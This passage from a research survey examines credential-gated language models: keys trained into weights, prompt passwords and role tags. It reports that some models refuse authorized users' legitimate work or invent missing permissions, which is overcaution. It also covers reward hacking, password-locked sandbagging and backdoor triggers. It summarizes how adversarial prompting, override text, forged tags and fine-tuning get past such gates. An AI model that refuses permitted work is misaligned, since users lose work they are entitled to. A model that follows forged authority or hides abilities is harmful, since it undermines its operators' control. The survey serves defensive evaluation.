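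Learning one token helps an attacker much more when the key is a readable phrase than when it is random. An attacker who learned one of SudoLM's ten tokens would still have to guess about 135 bits, provided that the model really requires the other nine. Khilar also found ways to train a backdoor that his method missed. It identified none of the triggers in 16 models trained in one of these ways, and none in two trigger designs trained specifically to evade his measurement. An owner could use the same techniques to hide a key, but that would also make the model harder to audit.

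Researchers have had less success recovering triggers that are conditions or topics, which are more like tags than keys. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reconstructed conditions such as "the year is 2028" in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. Being harder to recover gives tags little practical advantage, since they are easy to guess.

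All these methods except guessing require the model's files, so an outsider who can only send queries can't use them. A thief who has the weights may not need the key to misuse the stolen copy, but he could use the key on the agency's live system or give it to others to use there. If that system accepts keys that users type, one stolen copy could compromise every deployment that shares the key.

### Credentials that a prompt only describes

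An operator who writes the rule into the system prompt instead of the weights can change the password or the user's permissions without retraining. The symposium prompt that GPT-4o mishandled comes from PasswordEval, the set of 500 such scenarios in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*. In each, a user asks for the secret with or without the password.

| Model | Revealed neither secret nor password without a valid password | Revealed the secret with the right password |
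|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 63.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% |
| o3 | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% |

The strongest models almost never revealed the secret to users without the password, but they turned away 5% to 17% of users with the right one, even though the prompt included a worked example of the correct behavior. Some of these failures may come from the scoring, which required the secret word for word and counted a reply as wrong if it repeated the password. When the user wrapped the request in a standard text meant to override the model's rules, GPT-4o still never revealed the secret to users without the password, but it gave it to only 38% of users who had the right one. With the same text, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld the secret from users without the password only 40% of the time, down from 100%.

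A harder version required between two and ten passwords in order. Each invalid attempt got one password slightly wrong, such as "SERVER-KEY-88" instead of "SERVER-KEY-99". Most models became less accurate as the number of passwords grew, and letting them reason before answering helped only slightly. The paper recommends checking passwords in software, which can easily compare strings exactly.

PasswordEval tested models from 2025 on a very artificial task. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models as office agents that could read files and send messages. Each of the 135 scenarios came in two versions with the same request but opposite authorizations. In one scenario, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should comply if a header from the serving system identifies the memo's author as a verified employee, but not if it identifies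 the author as an unverified outsider. A model passes only if it gets both versions right, so always refusing or always complying earns no credit.

Without information about authorization, the two versions in each pair were identical, and the models passed 5.8% of pairs by chance. With labels showing who wrote each document and a list of what the user was allowed to do, they passed 49%. The improvement came almost entirely from refusing 86% of unauthorized requests instead of 40%. The models completed between 61% and 63% of authorized requests under every condition.

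This is a serious weakness in a permission credential, whose purpose is to get legitimate work done. In an audit of 500 failures on authorized requests, the model refused in 22% because the material was sensitive, with objections such as "this is HR data". In another 12%, it claimed that the user lacked a permission, with no basis in the prompt. Blocking every unauthorized action in software would raise the pass rate only to 63%, because software can't make the model carry out a request it refuses. Fine-tuning might. SudoLM answered medical queries almost perfectly when given the key, which suggests that fine-tuning can work for simple questions. No comparable test exists for a gated model working as an agent.

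The models also differed greatly. Four of them, including GPT-5.4, refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. An agency that wrote one set of labels for several models would therefore get very different access rules from each.

### Tags against keys

Siu and colleagues, whose labels are tags, tested whether models would follow forged ones. They told the models to trust only headers from the serving system, then placed false statements of authority inside documents. The models followed the forgeries in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants of permission. A model may therefore accept a forged tag even if it understands where a genuine one belongs.

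Developers' published rules for their models already call for suspicion of such claims. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) says that Claude usually can't verify whom it is talking to. It advises Claude to be wary of text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, and to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behavior than about those that restrict it. Operators can still tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupation. OpenAI's Model Spec also bases an instruction's authority on the channel it arrives through, and by default gives no authority to instructions inside quoted text or tool results. Under either set of rules, "authorized government analyst" should count for much more in the system prompt than in the user's message.

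A key has a clear advantage over a tag if a fault in the serving system lets an outsider write in the place reserved for credentials. The outsider can write a plausible tag immediately but still has to find the key, so the key's secrecy is a useful second barrier if the model checks the key strictly.

Tags are better than keys in most other respects. A tag can specify a scope, such as foreign intelligence but not domestic surveillance. The serving system can write a different tag for each request, so removing a user or narrowing her role takes effect at once. Outsiders could have guessed a tag's contents anyway, so a leaked tag doesn't need to be replaced. The serving system can also mark genuine tags with a special token that its software never produces from users' text. This makes tags much harder to forge and doesn't require a secret. For an agency with a reliable login system, a protected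 tag is probably the better choice, perhaps with a key as a backup.

### Tests that would settle the question

Whether a trained key counts as a credential depends mostly on whether near-copies of it also work, which is easy to test. A tester could take a SudoLM-style model and replace one token of the key, then two, up to all ten. She could also shuffle the tokens, shorten the key and move it into the user's message. At each step she would compare the rate of privileged answers with the rate when no key is present, since some requests get through [without any key at all](#). To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one near-copy in 1,000 works, she would need about 3,000 attempts at that step without a success.

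Someone who doesn't know the key should then try to recover it from the weights, using the 2026 methods and improved versions of them. If recovery fails and near-copies of the key don't work, the key is a strong shared password, but it still wouldn't identify anyone, so the agency would also need the login. The remaining experiment would compare a key with a protected tag behind the same login, while testers try to insert each through ordinary user text. If they can't insert either, the key's secrecy adds little, and the agency can avoid guarding and replacing it.

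## Whether the model keeps refusing without the key

Even an unguessable key protects nothing if people can get privileged answers without it. An outsider might get them by wording a request cleverly. The owner might also make them available without the key by accident, because every later round of training changes the weights that produce the refusals.

Liu and colleagues tested whether SudoLM kept refusing when it was given plain questions or random wrong keys. They did not test whether its refusals held up against further training or adversarial prompting (requests written to get around a refusal). Li and Kim ran both of those missing tests on a copy of SudoLM they built themselves.

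### SudoLM retested

Li and Kim used the same 10-token key as Liu and colleagues to train two gates into Llama 2 7B, one for medicine and one for the 20 restricted authors. For the medical gate, they mixed the same forum questions with an equal number of public examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

The table compares their results with the published ones for the same base model.

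| | Medical gate, published | Medical gate, retest | Author gate, published | Author gate, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.7% | 93.0% | 96.1% | 67.4% |
| Legitimate queries answered | 100% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 67.9% |
| Bypass on plain questions | 0.8% | 0.27% | 17% | 66.94% |
| Bypass under adversarial prompting | Not tested | 45.73% | Not tested | 85.56% |

The medical gate worked well on plain questions and leaked slightly less than the original model. But adversarial prompting got answers to nearly half of the questions the model should have refused.

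Taken at face value, the figures for the author gate mean that it made almost no difference. The model refused 33% of the questions it should have refused, a bypass rate of 66.94%, and 32% of those it should have answered. However, Li and Kim also report a precision of 96.81% for this gate, which would mean a bypass rate of about 22% on a test set like the original one. The precision and the bypass rate may come from different test sets, so the 66.94% is less certain than the medical results.

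Li and Kim also report a "misactivation rate", which for the medical gate almost certainly means wrongful refusal. That gate's rate is 9.23%, which matches the share of legitimate queries that the model wrongly refused, and part of the appendix says that the model refused about 9.2% of "benign queries". Elsewhere, the appendix defines misactivation as how often the model reveals privileged content without the key, but that would make it the same as bypass. The author gate's rate of 14.5% doesn't fit either meaning.

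### Why the retest came out worse

The simplest explanation is that Li and Kim's copy was not trained as well as the original. They wrote their own code because they found no official release, although Liu and colleagues' paper links to a page for one. Their copy also lost more of its general ability. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 41.8 to 36.5 after the medical training, while the original's fell only from 45.8 to 45.2 without the key.

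The copy also had trouble answering when it was supposed to, getting 42.5% of questions about the restricted authors right, compared with 87.5% for a model fine-tuned on the same authors without a gate. Liu and colleagues had found almost no difference between gated and ungated models on a measure of text overlap (0.933 and 0.947). Li and Kim suggest that having to work out both the topic and whether access is permitted leads the model to invent answers. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the original model didn't have this problem.

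The tests also used different kinds of public questions. Liu and colleagues' questions had nothing to do with medicine, while Li and Kim took theirs from Alpaca, which probably includes some about health and diet. Li and Kim noticed that the model had particular trouble with borderline questions. Such questions could account for many of the wrongful refusals.

None of these explanations gives much reason to doubt the medical gate's 45.73% bypass rate. That gate refused plain medical questions as reliably as the original, so Li and Kim evidently succeeded in training the basic behavior. The result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' findings, because they never ran a comparable attack.

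A more serious limitation is that Li and Kim tested SudoLM on only one base model, a small one from 2023. They chose not to try others because the results on Llama 2 were already poor. The version of SudoLM that Li and colleagues rebuilt for *Chain-of-Authorization* also did poorly, but they may have undertrained it.

### The same kind of lock on other models

In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) separately tested somewhat newer models. They trained DeepSeek 7B Math, DeepSeek 7B Coder and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse one kind of task unless the prompt contained a password. The locked tasks were mathematics, database queries, summarization and general knowledge questions.

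Four methods of adversarial prompting got past these locks in 12% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model, the task and the method. The best method succeeded at least 68% of the time against every lock. These rates may be somewhat too high, because He and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless. They also used the password locks as a baseline for their own design, so they had little reason to make the locks as strong as possible.

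He and colleagues' own design uses adapters instead of a password. After a user logs in, the serving system attaches a small adapter for each feature the user has not paid for, which makes the model refuse requests for that feature. To train an adapter, they first find the change to the model's internal activations that would make it most likely to answer, then train the adapter so that the model refuses despite that change. The same four attacks succeeded against this design at most 5% of the time.

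This suggests that the high bypass rates come largely from how developers train the refusals, and that better training can greatly lower those rates. A developer could presumably train a keyed gate the same way, though He and colleagues didn't try it. Saha and colleagues' version of GPT-4o, a larger model, also resisted one attack almost completely.

He and colleagues also found that locking a second task mostly undid the first lock. The math model had solved 40% of test problems before any locking and 0% once its math was locked. After they locked database queries as well, it solved 35% without the password. An agency that wanted separate keys for several subjects would need to check every old lock each time it added a new one.

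### What ordinary updates do to the gate

Owners often train their models further to add knowledge or improve performance on a task. Li and Kim imitated this routine training, rather than an attack, by training their medical model further on either Alpaca or Dolly, two general instruction datasets. Alpaca had already supplied the public examples for the gate.

The gate's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 85.99% after Dolly and to 71.52% after Alpaca. These figures understate the damage, because only about a quarter of the test queries were medical questions without the key. A model with no gate at all would score 75%. With that mix of queries, the share of keyless medical questions that the model answered can be calculated from its precision $P$ and recall $R$:

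$$\text{bypass rate} = 3R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right).$$

| Further training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Medical questions answered without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 99.89% | 90.76% | 0.3% |
| Dolly | 85.99% | 88.81% | 93.03% | about 35% |
| Alpaca | 71.52% | 76.13% | 90.35% | about 85% |

The first row agrees with the 0.27% that Li and Kim measured directly, which suggests that the calculation is right. After ordinary training on Alpaca, then, the model answered most medical questions from anyone who asked. The author gate's accuracy rose after both updates, from 67.4% to as much as 78.85%, because the model was answering more of the legitimate questions. Its precision fell, so security did not improve.

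The mix of data in the original training also affects how reliably the model refuses without the key. When Li and Kim tripled the number of public examples, wrongful refusals fell from 9.2% to 6.4%. But precision also fell, from 99.9% to 97.9%, which on the same mix of test queries would mean a bypass rate of about 6%. Reducing wrongful refusals may therefore make the model easier to bypass.

### Why fingerprints last longer

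The ownership fingerprints that Li and Kim tested survived far more. Every secret string still produced the fixed phrase after further training on Alpaca, on Dolly and on a set of math problems, including when the team first deleted the least important 20% of the weights. The fingerprints began to fail only when the team removed 40% or more of the weights and then trained the model again. After the team removed half the weights, one of the eight strings still worked, but it stopped working after further training.

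The difference makes sense given how fine-tuning works. Let $m(x)$ be the model's preference for a refusal $r$ over a detailed answer $a$ to question $x$:

$$m(x) = \log f_\theta(r \mid x) - \log f_\theta(a \mid x).$$

One small training step of size $\eta$ on some other question $x'$, with answer $a'$, changes this preference by approximately

$$\Delta m(x) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta m(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(a' \mid x').$$

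The dot product measures how much the two questions depend on the same weights in the same way. A medical question without a key resembles the questions in Alpaca, whose examples mostly teach the model to answer, so each training step tends to reduce $m(x)$ slightly until the model answers. A fingerprint's secret string doesn't resemble anything in Alpaca, so the dot product is close to zero and training leaves the link between the string and its phrase intact.

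SudoLM's two-step decision adds to the problem. If further training makes the model worse at judging which questions are privileged, it will answer them without the key, even if it still recognizes the key perfectly. The medical results fit this account, because after both updates the model still answered over 90% of legitimate queries but refused less often when it should have.

SafeTrigger, the hidden prompt that switches refusals on, also held up well. Its model complied with 5.45% of harmful requests before the updates, 7.27% after Dolly and 8.0% after Alpaca. These results can't be compared fairly with SudoLM's, because Li and Kim put SafeTrigger's safety examples back into the data for each update. This is realistic for SafeTrigger, whose provider controls the training. The owner of a gated model could do the same, which might prevent much of the loss of refusals, but Li and Kim didn't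 test it.

SafeTrigger did much worse against deliberate attacks. Adversarial prompting raised the rate of harmful answers to 94.55%, about the same as with no defense. A customer could also weaken it by training the model to give harmful answers when a rival trigger is present. Adding 11 examples with the rival trigger raised the rate to 18.86%, and the rate ranged from 12.83% to 33.21% under other training settings. When all 100 of the customer's harmful examples carried the rival trigger as well, the rate was 26.79%.

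### What someone with the weights can do

Research on people who have a model's weights began with the separate question of whether safety testers can uncover a model's hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this by hiding models' abilities behind a password. Without the password, the models answered as a much weaker model would, rather than refusing.

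For each question $x$, the team collected an answer from a strong model, $\pi^{\text{strong}}$, and one from a weak model, $\pi^{\text{weak}}$. With $p$ as the password, the training set was

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(p + x + p,\; y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on this set produced the lock. In the programming version, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote code at its full ability when the prompt contained the password and otherwise imitated Pythia 1B, a far less capable model.

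The team then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information.

Training on examples from one locked subject usually restored the model's ability in the other locked subjects too, even when each had its own password. An agency therefore cannot rely on separate passwords to contain a breach. However, training on a subject that the team had never locked did little to unlock the others.

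Someone with no good examples could still try reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked poorly for mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution. A privileged skill would therefore be better protected if outsiders could neither demonstrate nor recognize it. The depot analysis might be such a skill to some extent, but a competent outsider could probably write a passable example.

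Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to make their locks hard to remove. In a toy experiment, they found that models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had been locked later by fine-tuning.

Later results on fine-tuning are more mixed, but they give no reason to trust the locks. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports opening password locks on eleven models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, by intervening in their internal processing, which worked as well as fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that fine-tuning two password-locked Mistral models brought their average accuracy to only 18% to 39%. The paper's own method, which changes the weights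 in a more targeted way, reached about 52% on both, and methods that changed only the input reached 50% to 58%. These locks resisted fine-tuning better than those from 2024, but changing only the input could still open them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock without the password than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own. This limits what researchers can learn about deceptive models from password locks, and it is a more direct warning to owners of gated models, because a permission key is a password lock.

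El Feghali and colleagues argue that any key in the prompt has this weakness. In their alternative, the key rearranges some of the model's weights. To test it, they hid 400 invented biographies in a model with 180 million weights and then attacked it. An attacker who fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies recovered none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Applying up to 90% of the correct rearrangements also barely helped.

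These results are impressive, but they concern isolated facts. An attacker who wants a general skill, such as following instructions, could train it into the public version, as with any other open model. The team also acknowledges that it tested only three of many possible attacks, and that a simple test of the weights partly reveals which weights the key moves.

Developers should therefore assume that anyone who holds a gated model's weights, or can fine-tune it through a service, can unlock it. Protection has to come from keeping the weights secure and controlling who can fine-tune the model.

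### Gates that depend on a role

A tag such as "authorized government analyst" requires more of the model than a key does, because the model has to determine what that role may see. Two studies from 2025 measured how often small fine-tuned models get this wrong, mostly in tests that didn't involve an attack.

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented organizations with 20 roles and fine-tuned six open models to answer or refuse according to the role in the prompt. When the models wrote full replies, they answered 24% to 34% of unauthorized requests on one dataset and 30% to 50% on another. They also refused 5% to 23% of authorized requests. The same models did somewhat better when trained to output only a decision to grant or deny access, but they still granted 20% to 34% of unauthorized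 requests.

The error rate depended heavily on what was wrong with the role. The models that wrote full replies refused people from outside the organization 76% to 100% of the time. They refused only 50% to 76% of the time when a real role lacked permission, and only 40% to 67% of the time when the role was malformed, such as "1..2" in place of "1.2". Almheiri and colleagues describe an accuracy gap of 15% to 30% for malformed roles and fine distinctions, but some of the gaps in their results are wider. A serving system that writes the role tags itself can prevent malformed ones, but the model can still misjudge what a genuine role is allowed to see.

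A Llama model with 3 billion parameters resisted 70% of attempts to claim false authority or override the policy. Training on examples of such attempts raised this to 87%, but a 13% failure rate is still far too high for protecting sensitive material.

The other study used database queries, where software can determine exactly what each role may read. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave each database four roles, from full access down to a few harmless tables, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to write a query or refuse depending on the role. They compared this with a system that needed no fine-tuning, in which one model wrote the query and another checked it against the access policy.

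| | Familiar dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models: refusal F1 | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned models: unauthorized requests permitted | 7% to 8% | 19% to 25% |
| Separate checker: refusal F1 | 0.87 to 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| Separate checker: unauthorized requests permitted | 12% to 16% | 5% to 13% |

The fine-tuned models did about as well as the separate checker, or better, on databases like those in their training data. They did much worse on the new dataset, where more than 40% of their refusals were mistakes. They had evidently learned more about the particular databases than about how to apply a policy.

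Longer policies made every system less reliable. As the policies in the new dataset went from short to long, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned Mistral and from 0.90 to 0.69 for a two-step system built on GPT-4o mini. Siu and colleagues saw a related effect in newer models. In one group of scenarios, six of the ten models they tested did worse, by up to 15.6 percentage points, when given two kinds of authorization label instead of only the relevant one.

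It is also odd to rely on a model to enforce database permissions. Klisura and colleagues used ordinary software to work out which requests each role should be allowed, and a real database can enforce the same rules whatever the model writes. Their results are more useful as a warning about cases that software can't check, such as whether an open-ended question about a foreign army falls within an analyst's role.

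### What a decisive test would need

The most important missing comparison is between a gated model and one that refuses everyone. Adversarial prompting works on both, so a bypass rate of 46% isn't enough to conclude that the key weakened the refusals. A tester could train two copies of the same base model on the same questions, one to always refuse and the other to refuse unless a key is present, and attack both the same way. If the bypass rates were similar, the key would add little risk for the public, and better refusal training would help both models. If the gated copy were much easier to bypass, that would be a strong argument for giving key holders a separate permissive model.

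The test should use several current base models, at least one of them large, and Liu and colleagues should supply or approve the training code. Some of the gates should have their refusals hardened as He and colleagues did. The attackers should be free to adapt to each gate, and graders should check whether the answers they get are useful. If 300 independent attempts with the best attack all failed, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the attack works less than 1% of the time.

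The owner should also update two copies of each gated model several times with ordinary data, including some of the original gate examples in the updates for only one copy. After every update, the tester should measure how many privileged questions each copy answers without the key, because overall accuracy can stay high even when the gate has stopped working. If a small number of gate examples kept that number near zero, preserving the gate would be routine maintenance. If each update needed thousands of them, much of the advantage of maintaining only one model would disappear.

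## Whether unlocked behavior spreads to contexts without the key

A gated model can fail even if nobody attacks it. Training it to help credentialed analysts changes weights it also uses for everyone else, so a member of the public who asks an ordinary question might get an answer meant for an analyst. Confinement means that behavior trained under a credential appears only when that credential is present.

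In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether trained behavior spreads to other contexts. They fine-tuned small models under one system prompt at a time, then measured how often the new behavior appeared under other prompts.

### Which contexts confine a behavior

Let $B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$ be the rate at which a model trained under system prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$ shows the learned behavior under system prompt $s$. The narrowness of the behavior is

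$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} B(s; s_{\text{tr}}),$$

where $S$ is the set of other prompts tested, leaving out any that ask for the behavior outright. If a gated model analyzed privileged reports 98% of the time with the key and 3% of the time on average under other prompts, its narrowness would be 95 percentage points. A score near zero could mean that the behavior appears everywhere or that the model never learned it, so the two rates matter as well as the difference.

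Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, using two base models (Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B), four behaviors and 15 training contexts for each. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The training prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to instructions to play a merchant or an angel.

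Training a behavior under one prompt sometimes does almost nothing to confine it to that prompt. When Qwen learned to reward hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% of the time under others.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to how close each prompt is to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions. They suggest that all of a model's personas share part of this default, so training under a prompt close to it would change the shared part and the behavior would spread.

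To measure closeness, they ran each original model on 10,000 web texts under every prompt and averaged its activations at the last input token. This gives a vector $\mu_\ell(s)$ for each layer $\ell$. The distance from the default prompt $s_0$, which has no added system message, is

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \big[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_0)\big)\big],$$

where $L$ is a set of middle layers and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

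Prompts farther from the default were better at confining behavior. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract uses the word "similarity", but the results are about distance.) These correlations are strong for a measurement made before any fine-tuning, but distance leaves about half of the variation in narrowness unexplained in Qwen and about two thirds in Llama. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance to rank contexts, not to forecast how far a particular behavior will spread.

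They also looked for where in the prompt the learned behavior originates by restoring the original model's activations at selected tokens in a fine-tuned model. Restoring them at the system prompt weakened narrow behaviors most. For broad behaviors, restoring them at the tokens that open the assistant's reply was more effective. Those tokens are the same in every conversation, so a behavior that depends more on them than on the key might not switch off when the key is left out.

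A permission credential is probably close to the default persona. "Authorized government analyst" describes the user, and a random string describes nobody, so neither gives the model much reason to stop acting as the helpful assistant. If distance from the default persona matters as much as these results suggest, neither credential will confine the unlocked behavior well unless training includes something extra to keep it from spreading.

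### A deployment code that confined very little

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with backdoor triggers is the closest published test of a deployment code. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. The system message in every conversation was the same trigger. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance, with either the trigger or one of five other system prompts, and counted the misaligned answers. They also repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's default behavior.

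| Trigger in training | With trigger, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | With trigger, penalty | Other prompts, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The deployment code is x7k2qm9v." | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| "The session number is 849172." | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| "Today is 2031-07-04." | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| A persona: an alchemist's artificial creature | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |

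Without the penalty, the deployment code made little difference, since the model misbehaved about four fifths as often without the code as with it. The strange persona confined the behavior best, as the distance theory predicts, but even then more than a quarter of the answers under other prompts were misaligned.

With the penalty, the rates under other prompts fell below 5%, and the triggers worked about as well as before. But these rates are averages over five prompts, so 4.6% could mean 4.6% under each prompt, or 23% under one and none under the rest. The other prompts were all ordinary, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sentence similar to a trigger but with the wrong code would trigger the behavior.

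None of the questions were about finance, so the experiment measured a side effect of the training rather than the trained behavior. This makes it harder to tell what the result means for permissions. A permission would more often fail because the model gives privileged answers to people without the key, which could happen more or less often than the side effect.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether an arbitrary label can confine behavior. Many of them test inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad examples under a prompt that requests the bad behavior, then omit the prompt when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that this worked only if the prompt's meaning fit the behavior, and a random key has no meaning.

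However, Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant prompts can sometimes confine behavior too. When they taught a model to be French-speaking and playful, training with a fixed, irrelevant prompt partly or fully suppressed some traits when that prompt was absent. When they taught Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. They ran each condition only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But an owner can't assume that a key will confine behavior just because it was present throughout training.

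Using a larger model doesn't by itself stop unlocked behavior from spreading. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice, using system prompts that placed it in a quarantine mode. Naming the mode in these prompts did not reduce misbehavior outside it.

Teaching the model what the label meant before fine-tuning reduced the spread. O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in the labeled mode, and gave the mode's name its own token. After the same fine-tuning, the model gave risky advice without the label 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents. But other wording in the system prompt also raised the rate, to 38% with "sandbox mode" and 51% with the plain word "quarantine". The method failed in a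 model with 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion, although the team had tuned it only for the 120-billion size.

### Why the training needs examples without the key

In the trigger experiment without the penalty, every training example contained the trigger, so the model could do equally well in training by ignoring it and giving bad advice everywhere.

A gate's training data can change this by including the same privileged query twice, with a full answer when the key is present and a refusal when it is absent. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possible replies. A model that ignores the key must give the full answer the same probability $p$ in both cases, so its loss on the pair is

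$$-\log p - \log(1 - p) \;\ge\; 2 \log 2 \approx 1.39.$$

A model that uses the key can bring this loss close to zero. If the data contain only the example with the key, the loss is $-\log p$, which a model can bring close to zero while ignoring the key.

Zhao and colleagues' penalty provides a similar contrast without anyone having to write refusals. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid s_{\text{tr}}, x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x) \,\big\|\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big].$$

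The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the model $f_\theta$ on questions $x$ and desired answers $y$, with the trigger $s_{\text{tr}}$ present. The second term removes the trigger and compares the model with $f_0$, a frozen copy from before fine-tuning, under the default prompt $s_0$. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

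which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The model can therefore change freely under the trigger but pays for any change in its default behavior.

A simpler version, called replay, collects the original model's answers under the default prompt and mixes them into the training data. These answers serve as examples without the key. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to reward hack under "You are a helpful assistant", replay lowered the rate of reward hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 9.2%, slightly below the 10.7% with the exact penalty. They didn't report replay results for the four triggers.

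The penalty suits a developer whose starting model already refuses the privileged queries, because it preserves those refusals but can't create new ones. An ordinary Llama model answers most medical questions, for example, so locking medical answers behind the credential requires training on examples of refusals.

The penalty may also work differently in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on programming problems where it could cheat by supplying its own test function. After ordinary training, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt. A version of the penalty reduced this to 0.2%, even though it applied only under the default prompt, and the model kept most of its improvement at solving the problems honestly. This is useful for preventing cheating, but an owner who used reinforcement learning to teach a permission might find that the penalty kept the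 model from learning the unlocked behavior at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model happens to try, while supervised examples show it the behavior directly.

Examples without the key seem to work best when they appear under many different prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six setups with models of 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Each training set taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as giving historical background and giving dangerous sports advice. In 95% of the examples, the prompt requested the unwanted trait and the response showed both. The other 5% showed only the wanted trait.

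Placing the clean examples under a single standard assistant prompt reduced leakage on average, though it increased leakage for one trait, a poetic style. Spreading the examples over varied prompts reduced average leakage further. Repeating them until they made up a quarter of the training also reduced leakage, about as much as using five to ten times as many different clean examples without repetition.

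Leakage rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues mislabeled examples with the unwanted trait as clean, but mislabeling clean examples as having the trait had little effect. For a gated model, this suggests that accidentally leaving a few privileged answers among the examples without the key could cause more leakage than leaving a few refusals among the examples with it.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested clean examples on three newer models with 27 to 32 billion weights. Their label was a new token that users can't type, much like a protected marker that a serving system could put around a tag. Clean examples made up half of the training pairs. The table shows how much of the unwanted behavior appeared without the label.

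| Unwanted behavior | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Untypable label and clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a stated metric (score out of 100) | Qwen | 78.4 | 15.4 |
| | Gemma | 80.7 | 15.3 |
| | OLMo | 44.2 | 18.6 |
| Hard-coding answers to tests (%) | Qwen | 96.3 | 4.4 |
| | Gemma | 98.5 | 5.4 |
| | OLMo | 87.1 | 5.6 |
| Agreeing with wrong arithmetic (%) | Qwen | 29.8 | 27.4 |
| | OLMo | 14.9 | 18.1 |

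The same method confined two behaviors fairly well and failed on the third, so success with one permission would not guarantee success with another. Africa and Holmes also conclude that the method hides the behavior behind the label rather than deleting it. That would be a problem in a model that should never misbehave, but a permission can only work if the behavior remains available.

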